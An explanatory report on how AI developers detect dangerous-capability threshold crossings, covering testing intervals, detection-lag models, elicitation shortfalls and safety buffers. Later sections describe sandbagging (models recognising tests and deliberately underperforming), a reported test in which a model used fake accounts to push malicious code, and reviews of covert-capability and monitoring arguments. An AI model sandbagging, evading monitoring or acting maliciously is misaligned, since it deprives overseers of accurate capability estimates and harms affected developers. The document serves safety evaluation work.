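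A higher cost of delay is thus a reason to test more often before it is a reason to use a more sensitive alarm. If the developer can choose the best interval for each rule, the rule above costs about 30% less than a more sensitive one that has 95% power but gives a false alarm half the time. This holds however large *M* is, because frequent testing makes up for the less sensitive rule's misses. If a round takes a month to run and the interval cannot shrink further, the better rule depends on *M*. At *M* = 10, the less sensitive rule still costs less, at 1.6 units a month against 3.7. At *M* = 1,000, the sensitive rule costs less, at 26.5 units against 32.5. When tests are slow and misses are very costly, the model therefore supports signalling on weak evidence, which is also the reasoning behind an alarm line below the threshold.

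Duncan's model needs some changes before a developer could rely on it. It describes a machine that repeatedly breaks down and gets repaired, whereas an AI model passes a given threshold once. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts* (Del Castillo and Montgomery, 1996) extends it to production runs of limited length, which more closely resemble a series of models that ends when the company adopts the stronger safeguards. The chance of a crossing also rises as scores approach the threshold. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a master's-level study of a factory problem, uses Duncan's model to tie the interval to the current rate of disturbances, and the same logic favours shorter intervals near the threshold. The harm from a month's delay also rises the longer a crossing goes unnoticed, because the model keeps getting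 more capable.

The largest uncertainty is *M*, the cost of a month in which people could misuse or steal an under-protected model. Nobody can estimate it reliably. The best testing interval depends on the square root of *M*, so if the estimate is off by a factor of 100, the interval is off by a factor of ten. The developer can still make one useful comparison without an exact value. With monthly tests and *M* = 1,000, even the better rule costs 26.5 units a month, mostly from delay. If permanent safeguards cost less than that, the developer should adopt them without waiting for an alarm.

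## Models of detection lag built for AI evaluations

A control chart treats every test as a new reading of the same quantity. Tests for dangerous capabilities, however, vary in difficulty, and a developer may have many easy tests and few hard ones. Bova and colleagues' 2024 model accounts for this by calculating how likely a developer is to notice a threshold crossing when its tests cover some levels of danger better than others.

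### Danger levels and test sensitivity

The model places danger on a single scale, *y*, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples. At time *t*, an AI model has a true danger level *y*ₜ that nobody can observe directly. Each test targets one danger level. A test for a level above *y*ₜ is always negative, because the AI model can't yet do what the test requires. A test for a lower level may detect the capability or miss it. The developer's estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects.

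The test-sensitivity function *r*(*y*) describes how good the tests are at each level. Over a narrow band of the scale, the chance of a detection is about *r* times the width of the band. With a sensitivity of 2, for example, a band 0.01 wide has a 2% chance of producing a detection. The estimate stays at or below a level *y* only if every band between *y* and *y*ₜ produces nothing. Multiplying the chances of failure in all those bands gives the distribution function:

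*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

*F*(*y*) is the probability that the estimate is *y* or lower. The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *y* and the true level. If no tests fall in that range, the integral is zero and *F*(*y*) is 1, so the estimate cannot rise above *y*. Each extra unit of total sensitivity divides the chance of missing everything in the range by about 2.7.

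For a capability threshold at level *θ*, the chance of a signal is 1 − *F*(*θ*). Only tests with difficulty between the threshold and the model's true level affect this chance, because passing an easier test doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, and the model always fails harder ones.

Power figures from an ordinary test can be converted into sensitivities. In the standard example, a 50-task test under the proof-of-danger rule has 41% power at 10 points past the threshold and 88% at 20 points. Solving 1 − exp(−*R*) = 0.41 gives a total sensitivity *R* of 0.53 for the first doubling of effective compute past the threshold. For 88%, *R* is 2.12 over both doublings, so the second adds 1.59. The test is least sensitive just past the threshold, where early detection would be most useful.

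### Four examples with the threshold at 5

Using illustrative numbers throughout, Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and let danger rise by one level per time step. They compare strong tests, with a sensitivity of 2, and weak tests, with a sensitivity of 0.5. They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6.

| Sensitivity from 5 to 6 | Sensitivity from 6 to 10 | Mean lag when detected (steps) | Crossings missed |
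|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | just under 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 41% |

A miss here means that the AI model reaches level 10 without any test detecting danger at level 5 or above. The total sensitivity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 between levels 5 and 6, and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 between levels 6 and 10. The sum is 0.9, so the probability of a miss is exp(−0.9) = 0.41, or 41%. For the strong tests, the sum is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the probability is exp(−2.4) = 0.09.

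The steps have no fixed length. If one level of danger corresponded to one doubling of effective compute in the standard example, a step would last 3.6 months, and the mean lags in the first two rows would be about 2 and 5.5 months.

### Why the mean lag can fall while misses rise

When the weak tests lose most of their sensitivity above level 6, the share of missed crossings rises from 8% to 41%, yet the mean lag falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27. The mean covers only crossings that someone eventually detects. Here is what happens to 1,000 crossings under each set of weak tests:

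| Sensitivity above level 6 | Detected within one step | Detected later | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 393 | 525 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 393 | 200 | 407 |

The same number of crossings are detected in the first step, because the tests between levels 5 and 6 have not changed. The later detections take longer, 2.9 steps on average instead of 2.4, but there are far fewer of them, so the quick detections largely determine the overall average.

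Bova and colleagues therefore report the miss rate and the lag together, and find that the miss rate usually varies much more than the lag. Another solution is to include the misses in the average. If each miss counts as five steps, the distance from the threshold to the top of the scale, the mean lag rises from 1.8 steps to 2.8. The median over all crossings rises from 1.4 steps to 2.9.

The mean lag can also be short simply because the scale ends soon after the threshold. With the threshold at level 8 and a sensitivity of 0.1, a developer would miss 82% of crossings. The mean lag among the detected crossings would still be only about one step, because only two steps remain in which to detect them. A company that averages the lags of its known crossings has the same problem, since its records leave out the crossings it never found.

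### Dividing effort between easier and harder tests

In this model, the miss rate depends on the total sensitivity above the threshold, and the lag depends on how that sensitivity is spread across levels. Spreading the 2.4 units of the third example evenly over levels 5 to 10 would leave the miss rate at 9% but raise the mean lag from just under 0.5 steps to 1.6. When Bova and colleagues reverse the strong example, so that tests are poor up to level 6 and good above it, the lag grows by about one step. A developer that cares only about detecting the crossing should put its tests just past the threshold.

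This is risky while AI models are still far below the threshold. Every test comes back negative for a long time, so the developer sees no trend and may conclude that progress is slow. It may then cut the testing budget. The developer also learns little about harm below the threshold, which matters if the threshold is too high.

Testing only near the current frontier has a different weakness, which is that the developer chooses new tests using earlier estimates that are too low. With a constant sensitivity *r*, the estimate is about 1/*r* levels below the true level, or two levels for the weak tests. If the developer aims its new tests at levels the AI model has already passed, the error grows with each round.

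Bova and colleagues advise splitting each period's fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier, which track progress, and harder tests, which limit the lag at the threshold. They also advise starting early, because a developer that delays has less time to build the same tests and less information about how fast danger is rising.

In another simulation, competition between companies reduces spending on new tests as the rewards for releasing a model grow. The early tests keep the capability estimates accurate until the AI models advance beyond what those tests can measure. Just past the threshold, the estimates fall far below the models' actual capabilities, and the chance of detecting the crossing is very small. Evaluators can't predict this failure from the estimates' earlier accuracy, because that accuracy depends on tests the company paid for years before.

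### Simulated test budgets to 2030

The 2024 model takes test sensitivity as given. A follow-up, Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (2025), derives sensitivity from data on what AI models can do and what they cost to run. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which measures a model's 50% time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

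Bova projected this trend forward and simulated a test every three months from 2025 to 2030. The capability threshold was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is correct for work around the clock, but it is more than seven weeks at 40 hours a week.

A full evaluation included tasks ranging from lengths at which the AI model succeeded 90% of the time to lengths at which it succeeded 10%. In the cost data, doubling a task's length roughly doubled the cost of running a model on it. When the budget was too small for the full evaluation, the simulated evaluator dropped the hardest tasks first.

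The simulation compared two ways to turn the results into an estimate. The first fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the success rate to the logarithm of task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The second is a weighted score that adds up success rates, giving longer tasks more weight. Bova treats it as an extension of developers' usual practice of reporting the share of tasks solved. The logistic estimate showed no substantial lag even under large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it signalled late or, in a growing share of runs, not at all.

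In a simplified example, a test has equal numbers of tasks at seven lengths, each double the last, from 36 hours to 2,330 hours, with the threshold of 291 hours in the middle. From the shortest length to the longest, a model exactly at the threshold succeeds on 90%, 81%, 68%, 50%, 32%, 19% and 10% of the tasks. If each task is weighted by the base-2 logarithm of its length in seconds, as in Bova's score, the weights run from 17 to 23 and the model scores 66. The longest tasks cost about as much to run as all the others together.

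| Share of full budget | Lengths kept | Score of a model at the threshold | Further doublings before it scores 66 | Lag at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 66 | 0 | none |
| 50% | 6 | 64 | 0.15 | 1 month |
| 24% | 5 | 60 | 0.5 | 3.5 months |
| 12% | 4 | 53 | 1.8 | 12.5 months |
| 6% | 3 | 43 | impossible | no signal |

In the last row, even a perfect model scores only 17 + 18 + 19 = 54. The logistic estimate is still correct there. The model's odds of success on the three shortest lengths are 9 to 1, 4.3 to 1 and 2.1 to 1, so they roughly halve with each doubling of length. One more halving gives even odds at 291 hours.

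A developer could fix the weighted score by lowering the signal line along with the budget. On the four-length test, a line at 53 would remove the lag. But to arrive at that number, the developer needs the success rate at each length, and the logistic curve uses the same information.

Bova's costs cover only running AI models. Building long tasks and timing people on them is a separate expense, and Bova names research time and staff budgets as costs to add. Four human attempts at one 291-hour task would take 29 working weeks. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

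### How well the logistic curve fits

Bova generated the simulated results from a logistic curve and then fitted a logistic curve to them. The finding of no substantial lag therefore applies to a best case, in which the evaluator has the right formula and only needs to estimate its parameters.

Real results follow the curve fairly well, with exceptions. Bova gave every simulated model the same slope, and a March analysis by METR (2026) supports that choice. When METR hid groups of related tasks from its statistical models and tried to predict the results on those tasks, logistic curves with one shared slope predicted best.

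Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line. A developer that has dropped its hardest tasks has to assume that this line continues beyond its longest remaining task. If difficulty levels off just beyond that task, the developer will underestimate the model's time horizon.

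Failures on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. METR (2026) noted in January that its curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. In the March analysis, METR changed every result of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Dropping hard tasks gives the easy ones even more influence.

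The estimates are also imprecise when long tasks are scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at Bova's rate. The argument against the weighted score is stronger than the one for the logistic estimate, because the missing points in the table follow from simple arithmetic.

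### False alarms, repeated tests and a single scale

Bova and colleagues assumed no false alarms in the 2024 model to keep the mathematics manageable. Because the estimate is the highest level detected, a single false detection above an AI model's true level would cause an overestimate. If 20 independent tests above that level each had a 2% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one would be 33%. Adding tests would then make overestimates more likely while reducing misses.

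The 2025 simulation does allow estimates to be too high. It counts any estimate at or above the threshold as a signal, so an unbiased estimate would produce a signal about half the time for a model exactly at the threshold and sometimes for a model below it. The proof-of-danger rule would give fewer false alarms but a longer lag. Bova again calculates lag only for runs that end in detection, so readers also need to check the detection rates.

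In the 2024 model, misses also persist when the developer tests again, as in the extreme case of a reused task set, so only tests for newly reached levels add information. Bova and colleagues mention an alternative in which the developer retests the whole range. With new, independent tests at levels 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the total sensitivities in the weakest example would be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They sum to 3.5, and exp(−3.5) is 0.03, so the developer would miss 3% of crossings instead of 41%. The miss rate of real tests is probably between these two figures, because new tasks often miss the same capabilities that old ones missed.

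The single scale is harder to fix. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks come from combinations of capabilities, such as long-term planning together with deception. Even within software work, a task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model was unusually good at a few optimisation problems.

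Bova and colleagues also considered how to estimate *r*(*y*) from published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. They concluded that converting pass rates on groups of tasks into sensitivities would require further experiments to calibrate the tests. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for predicting a lag in months.

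### Faster progress since the simulation

Bova's seven-month doubling time is out of date. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new doubling time is about 3.6 months and that leading models can finish tasks about a working week long.

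The pace of capability progress may also be changing, though Bova held it constant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a shift of that size would move the estimated date at which models reach a given horizon by more than four months.

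If the horizon grew on the old trend from the leading models' 110 minutes in spring 2025, AI models would reach Bova's threshold in mid-2029. If it instead doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, they would reach the threshold in about September 2027. At that faster rate, the horizon would grow 1.8x in the three months between tests, compared with 1.35x on the old trend.

Faster progress shortens the lag from a small budget but doesn't reduce the overshoot. In the four-length test, the task length a model can handle must double 1.8 times past the threshold to trigger a signal, which takes about 6 months at the new pace instead of 12.5. By then, the model can still handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the threshold.

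The budget falls behind sooner, however. If the price of running a model stays constant, a full evaluation that keeps up with the horizon costs 10 times as much each year at the new pace, compared with 3.3 times at the old one. A developer that planned for the old pace could pay for about a third of a full evaluation after one year and about a tenth after two. With the weighted score, a tenth of the budget means a lag of more than a year at the old pace and more than six months at the new one.

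## When test scores understate what a model can do

A 400-task test gives a more precise score than a 50-task test, but the score can still be too low. If testers give a model poor tools, it does worse than it could throughout the test, and adding tasks doesn't correct for that. Statisticians call this error bias, as opposed to noise, the random error that more tasks reduce.

### A constant shortfall in the standard example

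Suppose testers always elicit scores 10 points below what a model can achieve. The model's average measured score then reaches 50% only when its true score is 60%. That happens one doubling of effective compute, or 3.6 months, after the true score crosses 50%.

More frequent testing does not reduce this delay, just as it would not reduce the delay caused by a threshold set 10 points too high. The table gives the typical overshoot for a test with no noise.

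| Testing rule | No shortfall | 10-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Every 4x | 10 points, 2x | 20 points, 4x |
| Every 6 months | 8 points, 1.8x | 18 points, 3.6x |
| Every 2x | 5 points, 1.4x | 15 points, 2.8x |
| Every month | 1 point, 1.1x | 11 points, 2.2x |

When a test understates a model's ability, adding tasks can make detection less likely. Under the proof-of-safety rule, an unbiased test signals 95% of the time for a model exactly at the threshold. With the shortfall, a 50-task test signals 59% of the time and a 400-task test only 1% of the time, because the larger test's error bars are too narrow to cover the bias. Under the proof-of-danger rule, a model with a true score of 60% has a 5% chance of triggering a signal with either test. Without the shortfall, the chances would be 41% with 50 tasks and 99% with 400.

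A developer could correct for a constant shortfall of known size by adding it back to every score. Suppose instead that the shortfall grows because the test picks up only 8 of the 10 points that each doubling adds. If the measured and true scores agree at 20%, the measured score reaches 50% when the true score is 57.5%. Progress also looks a fifth slower than it is, so a developer that plans its tests from the measured trend will schedule them too late.

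### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation is the most direct reason a test score understates what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim means little without a description of the prompting and tools used. It cites Apollo Research's observation that models often fail a task without tools but succeed with them.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured one part of this gap for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. They varied inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than most evaluators allow. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with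 a summary so the model could continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
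| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

In the standard example, a 12-point shortfall would add more than four months to the lag. But results varied widely around the averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are less reassuring than they seem, because the larger budget for those tests was less than twice the top of the usual range. HealthBench is better evidence that extra computation raises some test scores only a little, since its budget rose more than 600-fold.

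On 71 hacking exercises with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, all ten models the Institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit. Their scores are therefore lower bounds on what they can do, even at budgets few evaluators would pay for.

The shortfall also seems to grow with each generation of models. As the budget rose on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A developer that uses the same budget every year to keep its scores comparable may therefore miss more of each new model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve against inference compute and comparing generations over a wide range of matching budgets.

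### Methods invented after the test

Even the best testers cannot use a method that nobody has invented yet. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such methods had added to earlier models. They called them post-training enhancements and measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = *C*′/*C*,

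where *C* is the computation used to train the model and *C*′ is the computation that would have given the same performance without the enhancement.

One example is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

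| Type of enhancement | Example | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Answering questions with a web browser | more than 13x |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9x on many tests |
| Scaffolding (software that organises the model's work) | An agent that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | more than 10x on a programming test |
| Choosing between solutions | Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | more than 26x on a mathematics test |
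| Training data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10x |

Most of the enhancements gave a gain of more than 5x, and some gave more than 20x. In the standard example, a 5x gain adds 23 points, equivalent to more than eight months of progress, and a 20x gain adds 43 points. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, although some enhancements made the model need a hundred times as much compute to run.

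Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains they estimated are also narrower than gains from training. Giving a model a calculator raises its mathematics score but does little for its biology score, so a 20x gain on one benchmark does not make a model 20x better overall.

Adding the 2023 estimates to a 2026 score would count most of the gains twice, because leading models now normally reason step by step, use tools and work as agents, and a competent evaluation already includes these methods. The estimates still show how much an evaluation from before these methods would have missed. They also support using a safety buffer, as Davidson and colleagues suggest.

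### Models already in use

New methods can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Suppose a model has a true score of 42% with the best tools available at its release, and each year's new tools raise that score as much as doubling effective compute would. The model would pass 50% about ten months after release.

A rule that requires new tests when training computation grows would never trigger a test in this case. The developer may not know about the tool that took the model past the threshold, because enhancements are cheap enough for many outsiders to build. A calendar rule, such as retesting every six months, would cover this case. If tools improved at the assumed rate and the testers kept up with them, retesting would find the model at most 5 points past the threshold.

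To retest a released model, the developer needs a copy of the exact version in service without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer also needs tasks whose answers have not leaked into public data. Someone also has to follow what outsiders are building. If customers can fine-tune the model, the testers have to fine-tune it too.

Rerunning the old tools alongside the new ones helps identify the source of a gain. If the score with the old tools is still 42% and the score with the new tools is 51%, the gain came from the new tools. If both scores have risen, the test itself has probably changed.

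A company with many models in service can retest the most capable one first. Davidson and colleagues note that enhancements often work only on sufficiently large models, so if the strongest model is still well below the threshold, the weaker ones probably are too. If a hosted model has crossed the threshold, the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. It can't recall published weights, so retesting an open-weight model can only provide a warning.

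### Tests without hard enough tasks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a test can distinguish between models only in the middle of its range. A good model and an extremely good one both score close to 100%.

Suppose each doubling of effective compute doubles a model's odds of solving a task. A model that starts at 50% rises to 67% after one doubling, which is easy to see. A model that starts at 98% rises only to 99%, and that gain is smaller than the standard error of 1.4 points on a 100-task test. The developer sees flat scores and may conclude that progress has stopped. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

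The remedy is to write harder tasks, but these cost more with each generation. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost a hundred thousand dollars. The same essay describes a fallback survey in which researchers judged that Claude could not fully automate an entry-level remote research job at Anthropic. An opinion survey has no ceiling, but its answers depend on how well the respondents have learned to use the model, so weak elicitation is a problem here too.

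### METR's November update on AI research skills

This shortage of hard tasks most affects the threshold for automated AI research. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research and concluded that these skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR kept its scale of human completion times but added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models did worse than people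 at rating philosophical arguments.

Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which suits these tasks to reinforcement learning. Choices of research direction can't be checked this way, and the uncertainty about AI research is largely over how much progress on checkable tasks will improve them. A developer that relied on coding tests could raise the alarm too early if models still lacked good judgement. Relying on judgement tests could delay the alarm too long, since a model may greatly speed up research while people still choose the directions. Weak elicitation could also explain some of the poor judgement scores.

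Very long tasks add another source of error because METR has to estimate how long people would take. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as tests include longer tasks. ErnestScribbler found a bias that makes models look weaker. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, so a task that many people fail looks quicker than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that increase equals between one and two months of progress.

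Studies of how much AI speeds up human work avoid the ceiling on test scores but have become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long a task takes.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of AI research at Anthropic also drew on the company's training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same project, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

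### Models that recognise a test

The causes so far all involve a model that performs as well as it can with what the testers provide. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model's true score is 60%, and it deliberately fails the quarter of the tasks that it recognises as part of a test. If those tasks are as hard as the rest, it scores 45%. Its measured score reaches 50% only when its true score is about 67%, six months after that true score crossed the threshold. If it recognised half the tasks, it could never score above 50%. The shortfall can appear suddenly, because a new model may recognise tests that its predecessor did not.

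Models are getting better at the first step, recognition. In a November 2026 study summarised in *Notes*, METR's list of its informal research, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what models can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

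Recognising a test does not by itself lower a model's score, but it makes a good result harder to interpret. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real software developer. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. That test measured behaviour, but a low score on a test of dangerous skills is similarly ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or may be withholding it. Statistical analysis of the scores alone cannot distinguish between the two.

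*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after release.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Underestimating a model's capabilities matters most when a safety argument depends on what the model cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without Anthropic noticing. Its further claims concern the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly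 with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

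Someone can consistently agree with a conclusion and doubt the method used to reach it. Suppose a method gives a low-risk result every time the risk is low, but also seven times out of ten when it is high. Someone who started with odds of 9 to 1 that the risk was low should move only to about 13 to 1 after a low-risk result. Most of their confidence came before the result, and in METR's case that earlier confidence came from the models' limited capabilities. Those limits provide less reassurance with each new model, and they provided less than it seemed if the capability tests understated what the models could do.

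Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review, and they describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

### Why scores may also overstate the danger

Developers can reply that they get more out of their models than most attackers could. They have specialist engineers, versions without safeguards and large computing budgets. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than outsiders do. So even if a test score falls short of the model's full ability, it may still be higher than a typical criminal could achieve with the model.

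Test scores can also count successes that have little practical use. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks in a standard programming test. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The headline score therefore overstates the model's usefulness to an attacker who can't tell which answer is right. This matters less in hacking, where an attacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, than in biology, where it can take weeks to find out that an experiment has failed.

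The reply is convincing for thresholds that concern novices with little money. It fails for a government that steals the weights, since that government may match the developer's skill and budget. It also fails for a model that causes harm while working inside the company, using the company's own computers.

Even over novice attackers, the developer's advantage may be temporary. Once a capable outsider publishes a better tool, people who could never have built it can use it. Suppose the developer's tests fall 10 points short of the model's best performance and a typical attacker falls 25 points short. The developer's score is then 15 points higher than what the attacker can get from the model. If public tools give the attacker another 10 points a year, that margin disappears in 18 months unless the developer tests again.

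Some frameworks try to match elicitation to the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's rule that the resources used for elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the attackers in each threat model. It scores that framework 75% on this criterion, partly because the company does not specify those resources. A curve of scores against inference compute would make the rule easier to apply. The developer could read the curve at a few hundred dollars per attempt for a threshold about novices, and at the largest budget it can afford for a threshold about states. The same model might be past the threshold for states but still below the one for novices.

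## Warning lines set below the threshold

Infrequent tests, noise and weak elicitation all make a developer late to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. To compensate, the developer can set a warning line, which is a test result below the threshold that triggers early action. The safety buffer is the distance between the warning line and the threshold. In the standard example, a warning line at 30% gives a buffer of 20 percentage points, or 4x in effective compute.

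Anthropic argued for a buffer in its first policy, in September 2023. Companies train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests are slow, so a company that means to stop just short of a threshold may overshoot it. If the tests trigger somewhat below the level of concern, the company should end up with a model that triggers them but is not yet dangerous, and can then pause until the stronger safeguards are ready.

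The argument has three premises: capability grows by no more than a known amount between tests, the warning test tracks the dangerous capability, and the developer can respond in the time left. Each premise can be disputed, but the objections are easier to judge once the size of the buffer is clear.

### How large the buffer needs to be

In the worst case, a model is slightly past the warning line when the developer tests it, and the test misses it. Effective compute then grows by a full interval before the next test. That test gives a signal, but the model keeps improving while the developer finishes testing and strengthens the safeguards. Meanwhile, someone finds a better way to elicit the model's abilities. Measured in doublings of effective compute,

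buffer = test interval + noise allowance + later elicitation gains + growth during testing and response.

Suppose effective compute grows 10x a year and the developer tests with 400 independent tasks at every 4x increase. Suppose also that testing and response take two months, and that better elicitation later adds as much as one doubling.

| Part of the buffer | Calculation | Doublings | Multiple | Points |
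|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test interval | log₂ 4 | 2.00 | 4.0x | 20.0 |
| Noise allowance | (1.645 + 0.842) × 2.5 points | 0.62 | 1.5x | 6.2 |
| Later elicitation gains | assumed | 1.00 | 2.0x | 10.0 |
| Testing and response | (2/12) × log₂ 10 | 0.55 | 1.5x | 5.5 |
| **Total** | | **4.2** | **18x** | **42** |

The noise allowance is how far past the warning line a model must be for a 400-task test to have an 80% chance of detecting the crossing under the proof-of-danger rule. The remaining 20% chance of a miss applies only to a model that is exactly that far past the line on the day of a test. If the model is equally likely to cross the line at any point between tests, there is about a 1.4% chance that noise and bad timing together use up more than their share of the buffer. A developer that applies the proof-of-safety rule at the warning line can leave out the noise allowance, because that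 test already signals 95% of the time for a model at the line.

The interval between tests is the largest part of the buffer and the easiest to shrink. Testing at every 2x increase reduces the buffer to 9x. Using a test with only 50 tasks raises the buffer to 40x.

A buffer of 42 points would put the warning line at a score of 8%, where real scores tend to flatten and the test measures progress poorly. The developer would do better to write an easier test, on which a model 18x short of the threshold scores about 50%. The developer would then have to work out how scores on the easier test relate to the dangerous capability.

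### The first published buffers

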